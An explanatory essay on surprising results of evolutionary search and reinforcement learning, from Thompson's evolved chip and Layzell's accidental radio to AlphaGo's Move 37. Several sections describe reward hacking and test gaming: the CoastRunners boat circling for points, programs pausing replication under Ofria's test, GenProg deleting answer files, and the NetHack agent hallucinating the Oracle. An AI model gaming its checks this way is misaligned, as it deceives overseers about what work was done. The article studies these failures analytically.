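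Holding one of these cells constant, in the top-left corner, produced occasional stray pulses or a slight delay, but holding another constant, at the lower right, badly degraded the circuit even though nothing used that cell's own result. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate the role of most unconnected cells by claiming that the circuit stops working without them. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

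The circuit also depended on its temperature. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output flickered for one of the two tones. This did not surprise him, because the circuit had nothing to keep time with except the physical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature.

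When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. An engineer would want a design that works on any such chip, but the score had measured performance on only one. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly.

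### How the circuit keeps time

The cells remained unexplained until Thompson and Layzell analyzed the circuit more thoroughly in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that the circuit responds to the length of a single high pulse, which is half a cycle of the wave and lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The output reaches the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

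Oddly, the circuit appears to do nothing while the pulse lasts. Its loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and power consumption falls back to its idle level. Thompson and Layzell monitored signals from every loop and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for very short pulses they might have missed, and it registered none. Something must still change slowly during the pulse, because the circuit behaves differently after a long one than after a short one. They guessed that the cause was a parasitic capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge somewhere in the chip, but could not confirm it. The circuit did not work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate components, so the effect seems to depend on details of the original chip.

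They understood the rest much better. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse was, and two other parts turn the difference into a steady output. This works only if the connections between the parts have the right delays. The unconnected cells lie along those connections, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, which indicates that the cells fine-tune the timing.

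Thompson and Layzell could also conclude, without knowing where the time is stored, that the circuit is very unlikely to work for months and then suddenly misbehave because of a slow drift. Every high pulse returns it to the same fixed state.

Thompson had already explained why no engineer would have designed such a circuit. Designing it on paper would require equations for the interactions among all the pieces of metal and silicon in the chip. Engineers avoid this by dividing a device into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another, so that they can consider each part separately. A search that tests real hardware does not need to predict how a circuit will behave, so it can work without these restrictions. The circuit is an example of what Yudkowsky feared in AI development, a working product whose design is not of a kind people know how to analyse. It is a small example, though,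 and two specialists explained most of it over three years of intermittent work.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement through programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempts to evolve an oscillator on it, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell gave the search ten transistors and no capacitors, and set a target frequency of 25 kHz.

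Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min ÷ *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency in cycles per second, and *k* is a constant. The last bracket is largest when *f* is exactly 25,000, and drops to 20,000 if *f* is 5,000 too high or too low. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady wave. A circuit at 60 Hz or below scored only *a*, to avoid rewarding it for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. The equipment took 20 samples 100 microseconds apart, so each circuit's score depended on two milliseconds of output, or about 50 cycles of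 the target wave.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how these worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulated circuit that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high input resistance needed to pick up such a faint signal. The circuits were so sensitive that the output voltage of many of them rose when someone held a hand nearby.

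Layzell had already guarded against the mains hum, so he knew that a circuit might pick up an outside signal, but he had not thought of the computers. In earlier experiments, he had also failed to anticipate the effect of the oscilloscope. Some circuits used it as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it. Other oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again if the computer reloaded them by setting the switches in the original order, whether the iron was on or off.

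*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, retells the radio story without the ten successful runs. Those runs matter because they show that optimizing the same score could produce either what Layzell wanted or a radio. The radio is a case of reward hacking, caused partly by the bonus for noise, which he had added for a good reason.

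### Why a simulation could not have found the radio

To simulate a circuit, a programmer has to specify how each outside influence the simulation includes changes each component. Including every influence would make the program impossibly slow, so the programmer keeps those that seem relevant. A simulation of Layzell's ten transistors would have left out the computers on the next bench, the radio waves, and the copper tracks that could act as an aerial. A search using that simulation could have tried every arrangement of the transistors without finding one that received a radio signal.

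Someone could add radio waves to the simulation, but only after thinking of them. Likewise, Layzell represented the oscilloscope in a simulation, as a resistor, only once he knew that it mattered, and the simulated circuit worked. Bird and Layzell conclude that a device can develop a new kind of sensor only if it exists in the physical world and its components respond to many influences without having fixed roles.

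They knew of just one earlier device that met these conditions. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salt solution, where threads of metal grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded the system with more current, and therefore more growth, whenever it did what he wanted. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not designed it to be sensitive to sound. He grew other assemblies that could detect magnetism or acidity.

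The radio can look easy to foresee now that the explanation is known. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, warn that hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable such results were. Their collection also doesn't show how common these results are, because they picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

Evolved designs can also be effective without being original. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center notes that several algorithms arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented. Other evolved designs have been both new and useful outside the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues mention evolved antennas that engineers sent into space.

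### Krenn's tenth dimension

One of the best-documented surprises in physics, which was also partly a rediscovery, came from a program that Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to design experiments with entangled photons. Krenn was then a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger, and Dharna and colleagues print his account. The program randomly combined simulated versions of the lasers, beam splitters and other equipment in his laboratory, and calculated the quantum state that each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement gave an interesting result, the program added it to its set of components as a single new part, so later experiments could build on it.

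Photons are entangled when describing each one separately does not fully describe their shared state. Krenn uses colours to explain the dimensions of entanglement. In two-dimensional entanglement, a pair of photons is in a combination of "both red" and "both green", and measuring the colour of one photon reveals the colour of the other. Adding "both blue" to the combination makes the entanglement three-dimensional.

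Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a photon pair with three-dimensional entanglement. Any of the first pair's three possibilities can go with any of the second's:

| | Second pair red | Second pair green | Second pair blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pair red** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **First pair green** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **First pair blue** | 7 | 8 | 9 |

That makes 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities. Krenn expected the program to reach at most nine dimensions by rearranging the equipment. When he came back a week later, it had found a solution with ten.

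His count had assumed that each crystal produces one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal or the second produces all four photons. The paths overlap so that the photons appear to have passed through both crystals, whichever one produced them. The two cases are then in superposition, meaning that both contribute to the final state. Which crystal the photons came from becomes another property that can take part in the entanglement, one that the table does not account for.

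Krenn and Zeilinger needed several days of discussion to work this out. They found that the physicist Leonhard Mandel had used the same trick in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about. Nobody had connected it with this kind of complex entanglement before. The limit of nine was Krenn's assumption, not a law of physics, and a specialist who remembered Mandel's experiment might have questioned it. Even so, the program found a useful result that Krenn had thought impossible.

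Once the physicists understood the principle behind the result, they applied it by hand to many other cases and published it in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". Krenn says that none of them invented the central idea, and that they only analysed the computer's output.

They then counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers for a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of dots joined by lines. In this problem, an even number of dots are each joined to all the others, and the task is to count the ways to divide the lines into sets so that each set pairs off all the dots. Four dots have six lines, which can be divided into three such sets in only one way. There are 6 ways for six dots and 6,240 for eight.

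This coincidence led to a general method. Physicists can now represent a quantum experiment as a graph with coloured and weighted lines, solve a problem about the graph, and turn the answer back into an arrangement of equipment. Several groups have since observed effects predicted using the graphs.

Unlike Layzell's board, Krenn's program used only what was already in the simulation, because Krenn had written the rules for every piece of equipment himself. He knew all the parts but had not foreseen what they could do together.

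### The coils in the fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Coils produce the fields, which a control system has to adjust continuously to keep the plasma stable. Engineers had spent years refining conventional controllers, which correct each coil according to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Degrave and colleagues (2022) instead used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the job. They worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose physicists doubted that it would succeed.

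Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, described what happened in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The first successful controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. It used coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared that it would eventually break the reactor.

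The team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it. The new controller also kept the plasma stable, but without the strain, so the dangerous method had not been necessary.

Unlike the tone detector, this solution was easy to understand. The physicists could see which coils the controller was using and why that was a bad idea. According to Riedmiller, no human would have built such a controller, because people knew it was mechanically unwise. This was so obvious to them that nobody had included it in the training. The fix depended on having experts who recognised the danger before anything broke.

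### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn later applied the same approach to a much larger problem, the design of gravitational-wave detectors. A gravitational wave stretches space very slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure this with a laser beam. A half-transparent mirror, called a beam splitter, divides the beam between two arms 4 kilometres long. When the two beams meet again, a tiny change in the length of the arms alters the combined light.

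Physicists had designed all gravitational wave detectors themselves, sometimes with a computer's help in choosing details such as the laser power. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, let a program choose the layout as well. Ten mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with its own adjustable numbers, so the program could not try them all. The team instead simulated a grid in which every cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent is equivalent to removing it, so a program can get from one layout to another by gradually changing the grid's adjustable numbers, of which a 3 × 3 grid has up to 187.

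This let the program use a form of gradient descent. It improved about a thousand designs in parallel, favoured the better ones when choosing which to work on next, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or 171 years on a single processor.

Krenn and colleagues guarded against designs that would score well but be useless. They limited the reflectivity of the mirrors and the weight of the suspended parts, and subtracted points for designs that sent unreasonable amounts of light through a component. They also tested each design at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the program often produced what they call pathological solutions, which could do well at the tested frequencies and badly in between, much as Layzell's radio did well for two milliseconds.

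The program found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. The comparison was fair because Krenn and colleagues first optimized more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, the best new design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. It could detect such signals 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it would cover about 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space and should register about 69 times as many events. These gains are all simulated, and a real detector could have problems that the simulator leaves out.

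The researchers studied several of the best designs and identified the principle behind most of them. In LIGO, a beam splitter at the corner divides the light from one laser between the two arms. Most of the new designs feed a separate laser into each arm, and the light meets at the corner. This creates two outputs instead of one. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, while the signal from the gravitational wave has the same sign in both. A mirror across one output then makes the laser light cancel and the signals add up at the other. One of these designs uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt one.

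Their explanation doesn't cover all 50 designs, but they published the whole set for other physicists to study. The program had made the designs easier to understand by removing unnecessary parts. The detectors also have no hidden connections to look for, because each simulated part does only what the simulator specifies. Thompson's cells, by contrast, affected each other in ways that no diagram showed.

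Other groups have left more of the design to people. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of fictional detectors with the familiar L shape. Reinforcement learning chose the length and direction of the arms at two sites. A second program then adjusted the internal settings, using a simulator that calculates how a small change in each setting affects sensitivity. People can read the result directly because it is a list of lengths, angles and settings for a machine they already understand. However, this search could never have found the arrangement with two lasers, because its designers had fixed the layout in advance.

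## Simulated creatures and game agents that scored well without doing the task

Krenn and his colleagues had to guard against detector designs that scored well but were useless. Researchers who evolve simulated animals or train programs to play games often have the same problem. For decades they shared it mostly by word of mouth, because papers usually report only the version of the experiment that worked.

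Many of these stories appear in two collections. For the first, Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists for people who work with evolving programs and chose 32 of the accounts they received. They sorted them into four categories: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, bugs that the search exposed, valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected, and resemblances to living things. The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, adds cases from reinforcement learning and language models. The scientists involved told 16 of its 26 accounts for the first time, and the rest come from interviews, papers and blog posts.

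### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual animals whose bodies were connected blocks. A small neural network in each one set the forces at its joints, and evolution changed the body and the network together. Sims hoped for limbs that walked or bodies that moved like snakes, and he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring, so it could no longer turn its initial height into speed.

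Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a motionless tower. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now did nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air, which counted as a jump.

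### Goodhart's law

A simplified version of Sims's score shows how a sensible proxy can go wrong. Suppose a rigid creature *h* metres tall topples without slipping. Its midpoint starts directly above its foot and ends up *h*/2 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that gives

average speed = (*h*/2) ÷ 10 = *h*/20 metres per second

Here are five invented creatures:

| Creature | Height | Behaviour | Score (metres per second) | Distance walked |
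|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | Topples | 0.05 | 0 m |
| B | 2 m | Topples | 0.10 | 0 m |
| C | 1 m | Shuffles | 0.30 | 3 m |
| D | 2 m | Walks | 0.90 | 9 m |
| E | 30 m | Topples | 1.50 | 0 m |

Among the first four, those with higher scores walk at least as much as those with lower scores. An engineer who tested the score on these four would conclude that it works, and breeding from the top scorer would favour D, the best walker. But once the search can produce E, E gets the top score without walking at all.

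This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a tendency, not a certainty. If the simulation limited creatures to 2 metres, toppling could never earn more than 0.10, and walkers would keep scoring higher however long the search ran. A proxy fails when the search can reach an unintended behaviour that scores higher than the intended one.

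Evolution can often reach unintended solutions easily. A slightly taller creature falls slightly further, so every small increase in height immediately improves its score, whereas walking improves the score little until several joints work together. Unintended solutions may also be more common than intended ones. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, and wondered whether evolution would find a textbook design that steers smoothly toward it. Many of the robots instead spun toward the light in lopsided loops. They found that a very large part of the search space produces spinning, while the textbook design requires a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Spinning was also a good solution in this case, because it still worked at high motor speeds, at which the textbook robot could not turn quickly enough.

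### The boat in the lagoon

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task provides little information to guide a search. Most computer games award points along the way to encourage human players, so researchers often use those points as the reward.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this game by reinforcement learning. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. The humans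 were presumably trying to win the race, so the agent's higher score doesn't show that it was better at racing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the race takes 100 seconds, earns 1,000 points and ends the run, while circling in the lagoon earns 8 points a second. Racing then earns more if runs are limited to 100 seconds, because circling earns only 800 points in that time, but with a 200-second limit circling earns 1,600. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have circled on a track without a lagoon, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the scoring rules alone.

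DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate a more general point about shaping rewards, which are rewards for intermediate steps. These can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every position a value Φ and pays the agent for the change in value when it moves:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the number of metres of the course completed. A boat that advances 50 metres earns 50, and it loses 50 if it goes back. A lap of the lagoon ends where it began, so it earns nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners rewarded the boat again on every lap.

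Peter Whidden had a similar problem with an agent that played Pokémon Red. To encourage it to explore, he rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the picture. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent moved on to the rest of the map.

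### Hide-and-seek

Bowen Baker and colleagues used a reward that is harder to fault. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. In the first version, the ground was endless, and the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

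The teams then developed the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked entrances with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later in training, the seekers brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

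The researchers liked the blocked entrances and regarded the vanishing ramps as a bug, but both raised the hiders' reward in the same way. The hiders could push ramps through walls because the software didn't make the walls completely solid. Children playing hide-and-seek don't need a rule against this because real walls would stop them.

Closing one loophole may lead the search to another. For one experiment, Charles Ofria needed to stop self-replicating computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, but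 the rates kept rising. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, and a program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by monitoring programs in the normal environment and deleting any that would have replicated faster than their ancestors.

The programs that survived were the ones that happened to stop at the right moment. They were not hiding from him, because nothing in them represented a test or an examiner.

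### Robots that moved without their feet

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg or motor. They used a simulation to build a large collection of different gaits for the damaged robot to draw on. Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates by features the researchers choose and keeps the best one it finds for each combination of values. Here the features were the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the best gait was the fastest. The search found a gait in which no foot touched the ground at all, which the team had thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

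Sumeet Batra and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning. Programmers usually end a run if the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring which earlier steps were good. When Batra's team removed the rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, hardly touching the ground with either foot.

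Dharna and colleagues take such resemblances to show that exploits are not specific to one kind of algorithm. This pair is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two teams were searching for nearly the same thing. Batra's method was also designed to collect gaits with every level of foot contact, including zero. It is also debatable whether the elbow-walker exploited anything, since Lehman and colleagues list it among the valid solutions and a robot with damaged feet might need that gait.

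Better evidence comes from searches that were not set up to find the odd behaviour. In a two-dimensional simulation, David Ha's reinforcement learning experiments produced exploits closely related to those of Sims's falling towers. More than one kind of algorithm has also found ways to score points endlessly. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert. One player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points for killing the enemy. Because of a bug, the game did not deduct a life, so the player could do this again and again. The algorithm also found a way to complete the first level that left the game stuck, with the platforms blinking and the score rising rapidly. That raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. This second bug was previously unknown, although people had been playing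 Q\*bert for decades.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon whose layout changes every game. In one standard test, an agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. It earns nothing before that, so an untrained agent almost never gets a reward to learn from.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward for events that looked like progress. The game describes some events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare pairs of messages and choose the one that suggested better play. They then trained a smaller network to give each message a number *r* that fitted those choices, using the formula

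P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) ÷ (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

If *r* is 2 for one message and 0 for the other, Llama 2 should choose the first about 88% of the time. During play, the agent received *r* for each message in addition to the task reward. The program reduced *r* each time a message repeated within a game, so the agent could not keep collecting reward by repeating one event the way the boat had.

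With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. But the researchers examined how the agent played and found that it almost never went beyond the first level.

The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then approached another monster and did not attack, even if attacked. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The test recorded a success because it checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. The agent had to stay alive because the game has hundreds of kinds of monster. If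 each turn showed one of 300 at random, an agent beside a single monster would need about 200 turns for an even chance of seeing the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produce unwanted behaviour together although each produces acceptable behaviour alone. They point out that an agent trained only on the task reward did not find the trick. But that agent learned nothing useful about the task either, so its failure to find the trick is poor evidence that the reward was sound. The check for the Oracle was faulty from the start, and the second reward produced an agent skilled enough to exploit the fault.

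### Why a stronger search can find more loopholes

Random sampling is the simplest case of this effect. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole, the chance that at least one of *n* random candidates does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting the exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A researcher could try 100 candidates, see nothing wrong, and then use the same score to search 100,000 candidates, which is almost certain to turn up the exploit. One candidate that uses the exploit is enough, because the search keeps whatever scores best. Real searches also build on partial successes, so they can find long sequences of actions that random sampling would practically never produce. The NetHack trick is one such sequence. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the language model's preferences led the agent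 to explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game.

Wording matters as well as strength. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping almost the same meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Their method also did well, though with a lower success rate, on a version of the test that did not count successes during hallucination, so it could produce agents that did the intended task.

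Greater skill can even make a loophole less rewarding than the real task. A team at OpenAI first trained agents to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and then rewarded them for obtaining items. An agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by selecting it in the recipe book and closing the inventory too early. The item was useless but still earned the reward. An agent that had imitated a broad range of play used this trick and failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. Another, which had imitated only the first few minutes of games, crafted real tools instead. The researchers suspect that it already knew the basic steps well enough to reach later rewards that required real tools.

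### Constraints too obvious to write down

People tend to check a score by imagining how they would earn it themselves, so they overlook methods they would never consider. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code, scores each repair by how many tests it passes. To fix a faulty sorting program, researchers wrote tests that checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order. The tests did not check that the original numbers were still there, which any human programmer would have taken for granted. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate repair deleted the files, and then it and the other candidates got perfect scores.

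Specialists make the same kind of omission. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested formula for the energy, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected the formula, got a result that broke another physical law, and ended the collaboration. Their formula was probably accurate for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but the search covered arrangements far outside that range, as with the 30-metre creature. In another project, an evolutionary algorithm designed an optical system twice as good as two designs that an earlier study had judged probably optimal. It met every written requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

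People who judge the results directly can notice some of these problems, but only the ones they can see. In a 2017 experiment, people compared pairs of video clips, each shown from a single angle, and chose the one in which a robot hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to move its hand between the camera and the object, where the hand only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

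Constraints can be missing even when the score is just whether a player wins. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas held a tournament for programs playing five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entry, an evolved neural network that could choose very distant squares, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

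## Go programs: unexpected moves and unexpected losses

Unlike the tic-tac-toe program, which could win by crashing its opponents, AlphaGo surprised its opponents by playing better than they did. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go, and in March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Before 2015, the best Go programs played only as well as good amateurs, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

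Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling the last empty point next to it. No computer could check every possible continuation, so a program needs a way to choose which moves to examine.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind first trained a neural network, the policy network, on millions of moves from human games to predict what a human would play in a given position. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the copy played against randomly selected earlier versions of itself. These games provided the training data for a second network, the value network, which takes a position and produces a single number predicting who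 will win.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. At each step the search follows the move with the highest priority. In programs of this kind the rule is roughly

priority = *V* + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *V* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, *n* is how many of those times it tried the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term steers the search toward moves a human would probably play, but it shrinks for a given move each time the search tries that move. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

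Suppose, using invented numbers, that a position has only two possible moves. The policy network gives the ordinary move a probability of 0.9999 and the strange one 0.0001. The ordinary move leads to a 52% chance of winning and the strange one to 56%, but the program counts an untried move as 50%. If *c* is 5, the search tries the ordinary move about 15,000 times before it first tries the strange one. It then gradually shifts toward the strange move, which has received about 60,000 tries by the time the total reaches 100,000, so the program plays it. With time for only 10,000 tries, the program would have played the ordinary move without ever trying the better one.

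### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go teachers tell students to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. People who had worked on AlphaGo spent the next hour or two in DeepMind's London office trying to work out what its plan might be. Silver says the stone helped form a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

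After the game, Silver looked up AlphaGo's calculations and found that it had estimated a one in ten thousand chance of a human playing the move. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to AlphaGo earlier, gives the same figure in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* repeats it. These accounts all seem to rely on AlphaGo's own output, so they don't independently confirm the figure, which is a network's estimate rather than a count of what people did in similar positions.

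The estimate also doesn't measure how good the move was. The board had 325 empty points then, and a human would have been very unlikely to choose most of them, usually because they were bad. Move 37 was remarkable because the search rated it highly even though the network trained on human games did not. Knowing how AlphaGo worked would not have been enough to predict the move. Bailey points out that a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might have played a different move, because its training would have involved different random choices.

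### Winning by one point

Other moves looked like mistakes because they gave away points that AlphaGo could have kept. Its objective was to win, and a win by one point counted as much as a win by thirty. The blog post *Some questions after move 37* (2016) compares a 99% chance of winning by 1 point with an 80% chance of winning by 10. A program that maximizes its chance of winning would take the first. If every loss were by 10 points, a program that maximizes its average margin would take the second, which averages 6 points (0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10) rather than 0.89 (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10).

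Human players who are ahead often try to extend their lead in case they make mistakes later. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was supposed to account for that risk already, so extra points mattered only if they raised the estimate. A move that looked slack to an observer could therefore be the safest one available, provided the estimate was right. If the program had misjudged part of the board, a narrow lead offered little protection.

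### AlphaGo Zero and human players

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and no human games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Silver says that during its 40 days of training it found joseki, the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries. Later it dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play.

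Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after moves the program would have made. They found that people made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Previously unrecorded moves also became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. According to Scientific American, the researchers scored a game as more novel the earlier its first new move appeared, and after 2017 most new moves came by move 35.

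A new move in these records may not have been the player's own idea, because a professional could have copied it from a program. The quality score also depends on a program's judgement, so copying programs would tend to raise it. There is better evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on experts and game programs, reports that Go players serving in the Korean Army, who could not use the new software, did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. In another study it covers, decision quality began to rise after a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017, and younger players improved more.

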